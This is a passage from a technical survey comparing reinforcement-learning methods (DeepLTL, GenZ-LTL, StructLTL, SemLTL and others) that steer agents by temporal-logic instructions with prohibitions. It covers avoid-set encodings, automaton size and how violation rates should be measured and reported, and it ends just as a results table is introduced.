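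Experiments confirm that considering only one subgoal at a time can lower the policy's success rate. The parcel test of Abate and colleagues limits any such agent to a success rate of 50 per cent, and in *Jaxolotl*, Jackermeier and colleagues built a simpler version with a variable number of goals. The agent first enters one of two one-way belts. It passes the same goals on both, but only one belt leads to the last goal. With two or more goals, GenZ-LTL succeeded half of the time, while methods that take the whole task as input generally kept high success rates with up to 32 goals. GenZ-LTL also falls behind in Jackermeier and colleagues' variant of ZoneEnv, where zones disappear. The belt tests show that the agent can lose access to a later goal, but they contain no prohibitions, so they don't measure how often it breaks a later one.

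Guo and colleagues reply that the drawbacks of looking ahead outweigh the benefits. If a policy takes k pairs as input, the number of combinations it has to learn grows exponentially with k, while a small k gives little foresight. They add that an agent often can't see the zones that matter for later steps, so the rest of the sequence doesn't help it. To support this, they trained GenZ-LTL and DeepLTL with half of the environment hidden, and GenZ-LTL had a higher success rate and a lower violation rate.

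That result is inconclusive. GenZ-LTL also beats DeepLTL on such tasks with full visibility, so its lead may have little to do with the hidden half, and the layouts weren't designed to penalize an agent for ending a step in the wrong place. A harder test in *Jaxolotl* supports the reply better. When the agent had to explore the rooms and visit every goal before it received any reward, the methods that give the policy the whole task performed much worse as the number of goals grew. Some training runs learned the task perfectly, while others always chose the same room or learned nothing. So a policy that is given the whole task may not learn to use that information.

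Guo and colleagues concede that their method is myopic and may report failure when the instruction can still be satisfied, because choosing subgoals greedily, one at a time, can miss a solution. They suggest that if the agent could start again in the same layout, it could try the possible sequences one by one. This would help in a simulator, but a robot that has broken a prohibition usually can't undo it.

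### Constraints that look beyond the current step

Two recent methods avoid the handover problem by letting the safety estimate cover the rest of the task. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, find the edges that lead from each automaton state into a trap and turn them into a safety condition for that state. A function Qᶜ then estimates the lowest level of safety that will follow an action, with negative values for a violation. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward among those that pass this test:

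a = argmax Q^r(s, q, a), over all actions a with Qᶜ(s, q, a) > 0

Here q is the automaton state, and the functions also receive the current list of subgoals. The lowest level of safety is taken over the whole future, including later automaton states with other prohibitions. In the example, an accurate Qᶜ would turn negative while the robot was still speeding towards blue, before green was forbidden. Unlike GenZ-LTL, the method also checks each action during execution. But it learns one formula at a time, so a new instruction requires new training.

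Sharpless and colleagues (2026) analyse the handover mathematically in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*. They consider a task q U r, where q is the current prohibition and r is everything that remains afterwards. V*(x) is the best score that any behaviour can achieve on r from state x, and a score of at least 0 means that r is satisfied. They prove that replacing r with V*(x) leaves the best achievable score of the whole task unchanged. The agent should therefore end the step in a state from which it can satisfy the rest. If it arrived in blue at full speed with green just behind, V* would be negative, so the step would not have ended properly.

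They also show that the agent needs a reason to finish. In their example, the agent can move to either of two states, 0 and 1, at any time, and its task is to reach 1 eventually. Moving to 0 never makes the task impossible, so both actions always have the same value, and an agent that picks the best action may choose 0 forever. So and colleagues solve this by requiring the agent to achieve the best score in the shortest possible time. GenZ-LTL's discounted reward serves the same purpose, but V_h alone would not, since an agent that stands still violates no prohibition.

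Their theory assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, and it requires a separate V* for every remaining task. For zero-shot use, one network would have to estimate V* for remaining tasks it had not been trained on. It would need the remaining steps as input, which brings back the long sequences that GenZ-LTL was designed to avoid. A compromise would be to give the policy the current reach-avoid pair and only the next avoid set, for instance as a third merged lidar reading. In ZoneEnv this would mean at most 32 × 16 = 512 combinations, few enough to train on all of them. The robot would then have information about the green zone behind the blue one, but not about a prohibition two steps ahead.

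## Large avoid sets, large automata and other encodings

The examples so far have had small avoid sets and automata. But an avoid set can grow exponentially with the number of propositions that can be true together, and an automaton can grow even faster with the length of the formula.

### Avoid sets with overlapping propositions

If n propositions can occur in any combination, there are 2ⁿ assignments, and half of them contain any given proposition a. An avoid set that keeps the agent out of a must therefore list all of those 2ⁿ⁻¹ assignments.

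| What the agent must avoid | As a formula | Assignments to list, 4 propositions | Assignments to list, 10 propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 8 of 16 | 512 of 1,024 |
| a and b, each on its own or together | a ∨ b | 12 of 16 | 768 of 1,024 |
| a unless b is also true, as in ¬a U b | a ∧ ¬b | 4 of 16 | 256 of 1,024 |

Many combinations of propositions never occur in practice. For an early workshop version of their paper, Jackermeier and colleagues built ChessWorld, where the agent is a white king among five black pieces. Each black piece has a proposition, such as "queen", that is true on the piece's square and on every square it attacks. Of the 31 possible combinations of one or more propositions, only 12 occur on the board, and 5 of those include "queen".

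Besides length, the encoding has a problem with shared propositions. DeepLTL learns a separate vector for each assignment, so nothing in its input shows that {queen} and {queen, rook} both involve the queen. The network has to learn this from experience with each assignment, and it may handle a prohibition badly if the avoid set includes assignments that were rare in training.

### Boolean formulas in place of lists

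StructLTL replaces each list with the shortest equivalent formula, which Jackermeier and colleagues compute with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm. This standard method from circuit design repeatedly merges cases that differ in a single proposition. Their example has four propositions and the assignments {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. The first two assignments differ only in b, so they merge into a ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬d. The last two merge into a ∧ ¬c ∧ d. These two results differ only in d, so they merge into a ∧ ¬c.

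The formula has to be correct only for assignments that can occur. In ZoneEnv, where zones never overlap, the avoid set containing {green} becomes "green" rather than "green and not blue". The formula is therefore only as reliable as the designer's list of possible assignments. Suppose picking up a crate always sets off an alarm. "Crate" and "alarm" are then true in the same assignments, and the algorithm could turn a ban on crates into a ban on alarms. If the alarm later broke, the agent could pick up a crate without violating the formula it had received.

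The output is always a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a list of conditions joined by "and". The encoder follows this structure:

1. Each proposition has a learned vector of 16 numbers. If the proposition is negated, a learned linear layer transforms its vector.
2. For each alternative, the program adds up the vectors of the conditions and passes the sum through a small network f∧.
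3. It adds up the results for all alternatives and passes that sum through a second network, f∨.

The encoder thus needs 10 vectors for 10 propositions, while DeepLTL may need 1,024. It also uses the same f∧ for every "and", so a policy that has learned to handle some pairs of propositions may also handle new combinations.

For each step, the program joins the vectors of the reach formula and the avoid formula. An attention mechanism then adds information from the whole sequence to the current step. The weight of step i is proportional to

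exp(scoreᵢ − m(i − 1))

where the network learns to compute the scores and m is a fixed penalty for distance. Later avoid formulas can therefore influence the current action, which is impossible in GenZ-LTL. The size of this influence depends on m. With equal scores and the value of 0.5 used in ZoneEnv, the second step gets 61 per cent of the weight of the first. In the Warehouse environment m is 5, and the second step gets only 0.7 per cent unless its learned score is much higher.

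Jackermeier and colleagues tested the formula encoder by replacing it with other networks in Warehouse. A network that read the formula as a plain string of symbols got worse as training introduced more complex formulas. A graph neural network, which passes information along the branches of the formula's syntax tree, learned quickly at first but then became unstable. The workshop version used this kind of network.

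Shorter formulas make the policy's input smaller, but the program still has to go through the assignments to find them. In the worst case, the Quine–McCluskey algorithm takes time exponential in the number of propositions. Thirty propositions that can be true in any combination have about a billion assignments. In Warehouse, generating the formulas took only 3 to 13 milliseconds per instruction, compared with 354 to 421 for building the automaton. The program does both before the agent starts moving.

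### Conjunctions longer than any in training

To test whether the policy can combine propositions in new ways, Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents in Warehouse on conjunctions of at most two propositions and tested them on conjunctions of three. The agents had to carry a crate and a vase at the same time in a particular place. In half the tasks, they also had to put both down without leaving that place. GenZ-LTL ran without its merged lidar readings. The success rates are averages over ten training runs, with 512 episodes per run.

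| Task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry both into region A | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Carry both into region B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Carry both to the door | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Region A, then put both down there | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Region B, then put both down there | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Door, then put both down there | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

DeepLTL does better on the first three tasks than one might expect from a method that treats every assignment as separate. A likely reason is that the training goal "carry a crate and a vase" already includes doing so in region A, so that assignment appeared in training as one member of a larger set.

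All six tasks have the form "eventually", with no permanent prohibitions, so an agent that leaves region A too early can go back and try again. The test therefore shows that StructLTL can reach new combinations, but not that it can avoid them, as "never carry a crate and a vase in region A" would require. The ability may carry over, because the same encoder processes both kinds of formula.

Other results from the same paper suggest that formulas matter less for simple prohibitions, since DeepLTL can work well with lists of eight or nine assignments. One task forbids carrying a vase or a crate until the agent reaches region A. If the three regions never overlap, 16 assignments can occur in Warehouse, and DeepLTL's avoid set for this step lists nine of them. DeepLTL succeeded in 88 per cent of episodes, GenZ-LTL in 93 per cent and StructLTL in 80 per cent. Another task forbids region A and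 the door until the agent carries a vase in region B, which puts eight assignments in the avoid set. DeepLTL and StructLTL both succeeded in 95 per cent of episodes on that task.

The most direct test of larger avoid sets is in ChessWorld, where Jackermeier and colleagues raised the number of pieces to avoid from one to five. Success rates fell for every method, but the workshop version of their method succeeded more often than DeepLTL at every number of pieces. They didn't report violations separately.

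### Automata with many states and many paths

In the worst case, the number of automaton states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for length n. Most instructions need far fewer states. The automata for the finite test formulas that Abate and colleagues took from earlier work have nine states on average.

Even a moderately large automaton can have too many paths for DeepLTL, which has to list and compare them all. Abate and colleagues prove that this takes at most on the order of

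P · (2ᵏ · |Q| + C)

operations, where P is the number of paths that visit no state twice, k is the number of propositions, |Q| is the number of states and C is the cost of evaluating one sequence. At every point on every path, the search tries all 2ᵏ assignments and checks whether the next state is already on the path.

P can grow factorially with the number of states. If every state leads directly to every other state, an automaton with 5 states has 65 such paths from a given start, one with 10 states has 986,410, and one with 15 has about 237 billion.

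Real automata have fewer connections, so the number of states alone doesn't determine whether the search finishes. DeepLTL succeeded in 98 per cent of episodes on a family of ZoneEnv tasks with 83 states on average, but on another family with only 28 states it produced no action within ten minutes. Tasks in the first family consist of stages to complete in order, so their automata mostly lead forward and the paths are short. Tasks in the second contain rules such as "whenever you see t, go to r₁ or r₂ afterwards". New obligations can arise and be completed in many different orders, so the search can probably go through most of the automaton before it reaches an accepting state.

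Any single accepting path has its own complete avoid sets, and a breadth-first search finds a shortest such path quickly, so the long search isn't needed to find the prohibitions. The agent might then follow a slower or riskier plan than necessary, but its policy would still receive every prohibition that applies along the way. This shortcut requires a rule for relaxing avoid sets that doesn't depend on comparing all sequences, such as StructLTL's. It also still requires building the automaton.

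### Passing on the formula or the whole automaton

LTL2Action, from Vaezipoor and colleagues, avoids automata altogether. It gives the policy the part of the formula that the agent still has to satisfy, and a program rewrites this formula after every time step, a procedure called progression. For the until operator, the rule is

prog(φ U ψ, a) = prog(ψ, a) ∨ (prog(φ, a) ∧ (φ U ψ))

where a is the assignment just read. Take the earlier formula (¬green U blue) ∧ F yellow. After {blue}, the remaining formula is F yellow, so the ban is gone. After {yellow}, only ¬green U blue remains. After {green}, the formula becomes "false", and nothing the agent does can satisfy it any more.

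The prohibition thus stays in the policy's input as the subformula ¬green, and no planner can drop it. A person can read it, and a program can find most forbidden assignments by checking which ones turn the formula into "false". But the policy receives the formula through a graph neural network that has to learn what "not" and "until" mean, which seems to be hard. In Abate and colleagues' experiments on F red ∧ (¬red U (green ∧ F orange)), which first forbids red and later requires it, LTL2Action succeeded in 15 per cent of episodes and DeepLTL in 93 per cent.

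LTL2Action also can't learn from prohibitions that never end. The agent receives its reward when the remaining formula becomes "true", but as long as the agent obeys G ¬magenta, progression returns the same formula at every step.

*Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya et al., 2024) introduces RAD embeddings, which keep the automaton whole instead of splitting it into paths. As Jackermeier and Abate describe the method, a graph neural network encodes a deterministic finite automaton, a simpler kind of automaton for tasks that end. RAD stands for "reach-avoid derived", after the automata the network first trains on. The method can also represent a task as several small automata that must all accept. Five three-state automata have 15 states in total, while a single automaton combining them could have 3⁵ = 243.

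In this encoding, the prohibition is an edge into a trap. A person can inspect the edge, but the policy receives only the network's summary of the graph. The network has to learn that such edges are dangerous and which of them start from the current state. In return, the policy has information about all the alternatives at once, and no program has to list paths or choose one in advance.

### Semantically labelled automata

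SemLTL (Abate et al.) combines progression with a Büchi automaton. Each automaton state is labelled with LTL formulas. The main formula describes what remains to be done, as in LTL2Action. A second formula tracks goals that the agent must achieve repeatedly. For GF blue, this second formula is F blue. Each time the agent visits blue, the formula becomes "true", which counts as a visit to an accepting state, and then resets to F blue. The second formula lets SemLTL handle instructions that never end, which LTL2Action can't do.

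Since the program can compute the label of the next state from the current label and the new assignment, it builds only the states that the agent actually enters. A policy can't read the labels directly, so the program converts them into a fixed list of numbers. The most important of these come from a measure called trueness. To compute it, the program replaces each temporal subformula with a yes-or-no variable and counts what share of the combinations makes the formula true. For (¬green U blue) ∧ F yellow, there are two variables joined by "and", so one combination in four works and the trueness is 0.25. The policy receives the change in trueness that each assignment would cause:

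| Next assignment | Remaining formula | Trueness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground or {magenta} | (¬green U blue) ∧ F yellow | 0.25 | 0 |
| {blue} | F yellow | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| {yellow} | ¬green U blue | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| {green} | False | 0 | −0.25 |

The prohibition is now a negative number in the position for {green}, and its size depends on the rest of the formula. With six separate goals joined by "and", the trueness is 1/64, and breaking a prohibition changes it by only −0.016. Abate and colleagues also give the policy rescaled versions. One of these scales positive and negative changes separately, so the worst assignment gets −1 even in a long task.

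A negative number can mean that an assignment is forbidden or that it triggers a new duty, since both lower trueness. The policy can tell the two apart because it also receives the current trueness, and a violation that turns the formula into "false" lowers trueness by its full current value.

The measure misses some prohibitions that follow only indirectly from the formula. For example, F yellow ∧ G (blue → G ¬yellow) requires a visit to yellow and forbids yellow forever after any visit to blue, so an agent that enters blue first can no longer succeed. By the published definition, entering blue lowers the trueness only from 0.25 to 0.125, because the measure doesn't detect that F yellow and G ¬yellow contradict each other. The search used by DeepLTL and StructLTL detects the contradiction because it finds no accepting path after blue.

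SemLTL also provides information about later steps. For each pair of propositions p and q, the program works out the formula that would remain after the agent produced p. It then finds the assignments that would satisfy this formula if repeated forever, and reports the shares of them that do and do not contain q. In the parcel test, this information let SemLTL choose the correct room.

The same definition hides an important kind of future prohibition. For φ U ψ, it considers only ψ and ignores φ, so ¬green U yellow gives the same numbers as F yellow. Compare these two instructions:

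- ¬blue U (blue ∧ (¬green U yellow)), where the first visit to blue starts a ban on green that lasts until yellow
- ¬blue U (blue ∧ F yellow), where green is always allowed

Apart from a few measures of the formula's overall size, the definitions give the same input for both until the agent reaches blue. SemLTL may therefore have the same handover problem as GenZ-LTL. A lasting ban such as G ¬green, however, does appear in the input before the agent reaches blue.

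SemLTL doesn't solve the problem of large avoid sets either. It computes a change in trueness for every assignment that can occur. Ten freely overlapping propositions would therefore require 1,024 numbers, and several times as many with the rescaled versions. Abate and colleagues tested it only where propositions don't overlap.

### Inspecting the prohibition

The table lists where each method puts a ban on green and how someone could check that it is in force.

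| Method | Where the ban is | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLTL | {green} in the avoid set | Look for it in the set, after filtering |
| StructLTL | "green" in the avoid formula | Read the formula |
| LTL2Action | ¬green in the remaining formula | Apply {green} and see whether the formula becomes "false" |
| RAD embeddings | An edge into a trap | Follow the edge for {green} from the current state |
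| SemLTL | A negative number for {green} | Compare it with the current trueness |

An explicit avoid set makes it easier to find the cause of a violation. If a DeepLTL agent enters green, its input log shows whether {green} was in the avoid set at the time. If it was, the error is in the policy; otherwise, it is in the planner or the filter. An operator can also add {green} to the set while the agent is running, without writing a new formula or building a new automaton.

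The other methods have fewer steps that can drop a prohibition before it reaches the network. LTL2Action has no avoid set to filter and no path to choose, so its input always contains the whole remaining instruction. But if the agent violates a prohibition, it is harder to tell whether the network represented the formula incorrectly or represented it correctly and failed to steer the agent away in time. None of the five encodings guarantees that the policy will follow the instruction.

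### Results on large automata

Abate and colleagues compared SemLTL with LTL2Action and DeepLTL on randomly generated tasks of increasing size. They used LetterWorld and a version of ZoneEnv with eight colours, and averaged the results over five training runs with 500 episodes each. "Timeout" means the program produced no action within 600 seconds.

| Task family | World | States | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL | States SemLTL built |
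|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 alternatives of 3 stages, with a ban at each stage | LetterWorld | 233 | 0.57 | Timeout | 0.99 | 5.4 |
| 6 alternatives of 4 stages, with one ban throughout | LetterWorld | 1,072 | 0.12 | Timeout | 0.91 | 6.8 |
| 3 alternatives of 3 stages, with a ban at each stage | ZoneEnv | 83 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 5.1 |
| 3 alternatives of 3 stages, with one ban throughout | ZoneEnv | 18 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 4.5 |
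| 8 alternatives of 4 stages, with one ban throughout | ZoneEnv | 1,162 | 0.39 | Timeout | 0.79 | 6.7 |
| 5 rules for reacting to triggers | ZoneEnv | 28 | 0.87 | Timeout | 0.99 | 2.6 |
| 8 rules for reacting to triggers | ZoneEnv | 107 | 0.74 | Timeout | 0.98 | 3.0 |

SemLTL's main advantage is that it can act at all on the larger tasks. It builds states on demand, and in the largest family it built about seven of the 1,162. Where DeepLTL's search finished, the two methods had similar success rates, with DeepLTL slightly ahead in ZoneEnv. Building states on demand therefore seems to help with computation but not with controlling the robot.

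The comparison with LTL2Action isolates the effect of the encoding, because on finite tasks both methods track the same remaining formula and differ mainly in how they turn it into numbers. SemLTL's hand-designed features raised success from 12 to 91 per cent on the hardest LetterWorld family. SemLTL's training included no rules for reacting to triggers, so its results on tasks with such rules also show that the features carry over to new kinds of formula.

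On endless tasks, Abate and colleagues counted visits to accepting states. On LetterWorld patrols with a permanent ban, DeepLTL averaged 1.78 visits per episode and SemLTL 1.83. When the agent had to keep reacting to five triggers forever, DeepLTL timed out on automata with only 38 states, while SemLTL averaged 3.06 visits in LetterWorld and 3.73 in ZoneEnv.

SemLTL's lowest success rate on finite tasks, 79 per cent, is on the largest ZoneEnv family, where one colour is forbidden throughout. Abate and colleagues don't report how many of the failures came from entering the forbidden colour and how many from running out of time.

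## How avoidance violations are measured

A success rate such as SemLTL's 79 per cent does not show whether the failures were violations or timeouts. To judge whether an agent obeys its prohibitions, a reader needs to know how it failed and what counted as a violation in the test.

### Three outcomes of an episode

Guo and colleagues sort test episodes into three groups. The success rate is the share of episodes that satisfy the formula. The violation rate is the share that break it in a way that no later action can fix. The non-completion rate is the share that end without doing either. The three rates add up to 1.

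Formula 15 in their tests is

¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ (¬green U (yellow ∧ F (green ∧ (¬blue U magenta)))))

The robot has to reach blue without entering magenta or yellow, then yellow without entering green, then green, and finally magenta without entering blue. DeepLTL succeeded in 78 per cent of episodes and violated the formula in 12 per cent, leaving 10 per cent unfinished. With unlimited time, some of these might have ended in a violation, so the violation rate would have been between 12 and 22 per cent.

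The success rate alone gives only an upper limit on the violation rate. The success rate of 0.78 is consistent with violations in anywhere from 0 to 22 per cent of episodes, while a rate of 0.98 is more informative because it limits violations to 2 per cent. Tasks with similar success rates can therefore have different violation rates. In the same tests, DeepLTL succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes on one LetterWorld formula with no violations, and in 88 per cent on a ZoneEnv formula with violations in 9 per cent.

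A low violation rate can mislead too, because a robot that never moves won't violate any prohibitions. When Guo and colleagues trained DeepLTL on a simulated four-legged robot, it violated one formula in 5 per cent of episodes, satisfied it in 24 per cent and left the other 71 per cent unfinished. Episodes in that test end when the robot falls headfirst, so many may have ended before it came near a forbidden zone.

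### What each paper reports

| Method or benchmark | Success rate | Violation rate | Steps to success | Episodes per formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLTL | Yes | No | Yes | 5 training runs × 500 |
| GenZ-LTL | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 training runs × 100 |
| StructLTL | Yes | Only as curves over the course of training | Yes | 10 training runs × 512 (50 episodes for the curves) |
| SpecRLBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 training runs × 100 |

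Jackermeier and Abate infer from DeepLTL's higher success rates that it handles safety constraints better than LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL. This would follow if the other methods failed mainly by breaking prohibitions, but success rates and step counts don't distinguish violations from other failures. A higher success rate doesn't always mean fewer violations. On formula 15, RAD embeddings succeeded in 62 per cent of episodes, less often than DeepLTL, but violated the formula in only 2 per cent.

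The choice of formulas weakens the inference further. A finite run can violate only 8 of the 16 finite-task formulas in Jackermeier and Abate's main results. One of the others, F (blue ∨ green) ∧ F yellow ∧ F magenta, contains no prohibition, so DeepLTL's lead on it (96 per cent, against 89 for GCRL-LTL and 67 for LTL2Action) must come from finding the zones more reliably or faster. The paper's adversarial layout is better evidence, because there the ban on blue determines which goal is safer.

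### Breaches that don't count as violations

As with F (green ∧ (¬blue U yellow)), the robot can recover from some breaches of formula 15. If it enters green between blue and yellow, it can return to blue and try again, as long as it has not entered magenta or yellow by then. If the second attempt works, the episode counts as a success. But entering yellow before the first visit to blue makes the formula impossible to satisfy.

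The agent can also often recover from breaking the second prohibition in many nested instructions of the form ¬p U (q ∧ (¬r U t)). A designer who wants to know how often the robot enters green at the wrong time therefore has to count contacts with the avoid set as well as violations. If even one such contact would do harm, the formula should forbid a second attempt.

Formulas that no finite run can violate also make average violation rates misleadingly low. Three of the four longest ZoneEnv formulas in Guo and colleagues' tests begin with "eventually", so the agent can always start again. DeepLTL's violation rate is 12 per cent on formula 15, the only one of the four that can be violated, and 0 per cent on the other three, which gives the reported average of 3 per cent. Jackermeier and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting StructLTL's violation rates only for tasks that can be violated.

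Guo and colleagues report violation rates for GCRL-LTL of 8 to 11 per cent on the three unbreakable ZoneEnv formulas, and of 7 and 15 per cent on two unbreakable LetterWorld formulas. Under their own definition, all of these rates should be zero. Wall collisions can't explain the LetterWorld rates, since that world has no walls. Guo and colleagues ran each baseline from its official code, so the GCRL-LTL code may have counted any contact with a zone forbidden on the planned path as a violation. If so, its violation rates are not directly comparable with those of the other methods.

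### Time limits and crashes

Guo and colleagues end an episode after 75 moves in LetterWorld and 1,000 steps in ZoneEnv. A shorter limit can lower both the success rate and the violation rate, because it cuts off episodes before either outcome occurs. Slow methods lose the most successes, and GCRL-LTL often ran out of time even when the limit was doubled for long sequences of goals.

In SpecRLBench, Guo and colleagues attribute unfinished episodes to the time limit, but a crash can also leave an episode unfinished. Jackermeier and Abate's version of ZoneEnv has no proposition for walls, so a collision that ends the episode is neither a success nor a violation and counts toward the non-completion rate. Someone building a real robot would want to count crashes separately from episodes in which the robot was still driving safely when time ran out.

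The average number of steps covers only successful episodes, which can make a reckless agent look efficient. Suppose a robot needs 200 steps to complete each of eight layouts and 600 to complete each of two others, where it must detour around a forbidden zone. A careful agent completes all ten and averages 280 steps. An agent that drives straight through the forbidden zone fails in those two layouts, so its average is 200. A fair comparison of speed would include only layouts in which both agents succeeded.

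### Endless tasks

The violation rate for an endless instruction depends on how long the test runs. Guo and colleagues test such instructions for 750 moves in LetterWorld and 10,000 steps in ZoneEnv, ten times the training length in each case. Jackermeier and colleagues stop after 1,000 steps.

The effect can be large. DeepLTL violated GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta) in 39 per cent of the long ZoneEnv episodes. If the risk were the same throughout, the rate for a tenth of that time would be

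1 − (1 − 0.39)^(1/10) ≈ 0.05

The same agent would then have a violation rate of 39 per cent under one protocol and about 5 per cent under the other. Assuming a constant risk is a simplification, because some layouts are more dangerous than others and an agent on a safe loop may stay safe. Still, part of the rise in violations from finite to endless tasks comes from longer exposure, and reporting violations per 1,000 steps would make the two easier to compare.

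For endless tasks, Guo and colleagues count only violations of the formula's G ¬α part. This misses other permanent violations. One SpecRLBench formula includes G (a → (¬d U e)), which means that after any visit to a, the agent must not enter d before e. Entering d too early permanently violates the formula, even though the formula does not always forbid d. Checking whether the automaton has entered a trap would catch this case.

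The measures of progress also differ. For instructions such as FG blue, Jackermeier and Abate count how many steps the robot stays in the zone after it takes the jump transition. Guo and colleagues count the unbroken run of steps in the zone at the end of the episode. Suppose a robot stays in blue for 300 steps, drifts out, and later returns for the last 5,000. It scores 300 on the first measure if it took the jump transition when it first entered blue, and 5,000 on the second. The second measure is closer to the meaning of the formula, which allows the robot to leave as long as it eventually returns and stays. However, Guo and colleagues average their measure only over episodes without violations, so readers also need the violation rate to interpret it.

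### The same formulas in two papers

Eight formulas appear in the main results of both the DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL papers. The table gives DeepLTL's success rates from both papers and its violation rates from the GenZ-LTL paper.

| Formula | World | Success, DeepLTL paper | Success, GenZ-LTL paper | Violation, GenZ-LTL paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (a ∧ (¬b U c)) ∧ F d | LetterWorld | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
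| F d ∧ (¬f U (d ∧ F b)) | LetterWorld | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))) | LetterWorld | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| ((a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) → F (e ∧ F (f ∧ F g))) U (h ∧ F i) | LetterWorld | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| F blue ∧ (¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow)) | ZoneEnv | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green) | ZoneEnv | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| ¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow)) | ZoneEnv | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
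| ((green ∨ blue) → (¬yellow U magenta)) U yellow | ZoneEnv | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The ZoneEnv results agree to within 2 percentage points, but the LetterWorld results differ by 7 to 16 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the LetterWorld differences, because the standard error of a success rate of 0.87 over 500 independent episodes is only about 1.5 points.

The protocols differ most obviously in how the policy picks actions, and this difference fits this pattern. Jackermeier and Abate sample actions in LetterWorld but pick them deterministically in ZoneEnv, while Guo and colleagues pick them deterministically in both.

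A deterministic policy can get stuck in a loop in LetterWorld because it has no memory of earlier moves and the letters stay in place. If the agent returns to a square before the automaton state has changed, it chooses the same action as before and repeats the loop until time runs out. A policy that samples its actions will usually break out eventually. The first row of the table is consistent with this, because the 13 per cent of episodes that failed were all unfinished. When the agent succeeded, it took 8.1 steps on average, compared with 9.7 in the DeepLTL paper, perhaps because it made no random detours.

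Guo and colleagues tested DeepLTL in LetterWorld with and without sampling and found that sampling raised both its success rate and its violation rate. This supports the explanation, but they don't say whether sampling closes the whole gap. They also trained their own copies of DeepLTL, which may perform differently from the originals. In their paper, GCRL-LTL's success rates on the same four LetterWorld formulas are also 1 to 10 points lower, even though its published rule for grids doesn't sample and always takes the best-rated action it hasn't blocked. Something other than sampling may therefore have contributed to the gap, but the published results don't show how much. Running the same trained networks on the same layouts under both rules, and counting violations and timeouts separately, would show how much of the gap comes from sampling.

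Guo and colleagues argue that sampling actions is unsuitable for evaluation because random moves can by luck complete a task that has no prohibitions, and a sampled action may break a prohibition when the policy's preferred action is safe. The second point is a good reason not to deploy a sampling policy near anything dangerous. If the agent passes five forbidden squares and each time has a 1 per cent chance of stepping onto one, it violates the prohibition in about 5 per cent of episodes. But if the deployed agent will sample its actions, as StructLTL does, a deterministic test misses the violations that sampling causes. The test should therefore select actions the same way the deployed agent will.

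### Whether the forbidden zone is in the way

In a random layout, the direct route to the goal may not pass through a forbidden zone, so an agent given ¬magenta U blue can ignore the ¬magenta condition and still succeed. The violation rate therefore depends on how often a forbidden zone blocks the direct route.

With a reach-avoid interface, a tester can measure how much the avoid set reduces violations by running the same policy twice on the same layouts, once with the correct avoid set and once with an empty one as a control. If the robot enters magenta in 20 per cent of layouts with the empty set and in 2 per cent with the correct one, the avoid set prevented about nine in ten violations. If the rate with the empty set were only 3 per cent, a rate of 2 per cent with the correct set would be weak evidence of avoidance, because the layouts rarely tested it.

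Testers can also make the layouts harder. In their ablation, Guo and colleagues placed the forbidden zone between the robot and its goal. They also varied the zones' radius from 0.2 to 0.6 (the default was 0.4) and the number of zones per colour from one to five, adding zones only in forbidden colours because more zones in the goal colour would have made the task easier. All the methods got worse as the zones grew larger or more numerous, so a violation rate from the default layout may underestimate the rate in a more crowded one.

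### What zero violations can show

Suppose an agent completes n independent test episodes without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 500 episodes, the bound is about 0.6 per cent. For large n, it is close to 3/n.

| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
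|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A violation rate reported as 0.00 is slightly weaker evidence than a count of zero, because one or two violations in 500 episodes would also round to 0.00. With two violations, the upper bound on the true rate would be about 1.3 per cent.

The 500 episodes behind each of Guo and colleagues' figures are not fully independent, because they come from five trained networks with 100 episodes each, and a network that has learned a mistake will repeat it. On an endless ZoneEnv task with a permanent ban on magenta, DeepLTL's violation rate was 38 per cent, with a spread of ±24 points over five training runs, so the runs probably differed a lot.

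For someone who wants to deploy one particular network, the 100 episodes with that network give an upper bound of 3 per cent on its violation rate. Someone who plans to train a new network with the same method has only five examples to go on. If none of five training runs produced an unsafe network, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 45 per cent on the share of future runs that would. More episodes with the same five networks would not lower that bound. These bounds apply only to formulas and layouts like those in the test.

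### A checklist for testing avoidance

- Report success, violation and non-completion for each formula, and count crashes separately.
- Choose formulas that a finite run can break, and leave the others out of the average violation rate.
- Use the automaton's trap to detect violations, and count recoverable contacts with the avoid set as well.
- Include layouts with a forbidden zone in the way, and repeat the test with an empty avoid set.
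- Pick actions in the same way as the deployed agent will.
- State the time limit, and give violations per 1,000 steps for endless tasks.
- Compare speed only on layouts that every method completed.
- Give the number of violations and episodes for each trained network, with an upper bound even when the count is zero.

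## What the experiments show about avoidance

### Violations or unfinished tasks

Guo and colleagues tested five methods on the same 16 formulas and counted violations separately from unfinished episodes. Each cell in the table gives the average success rate followed by the average violation rate. The remaining episodes ended undecided.

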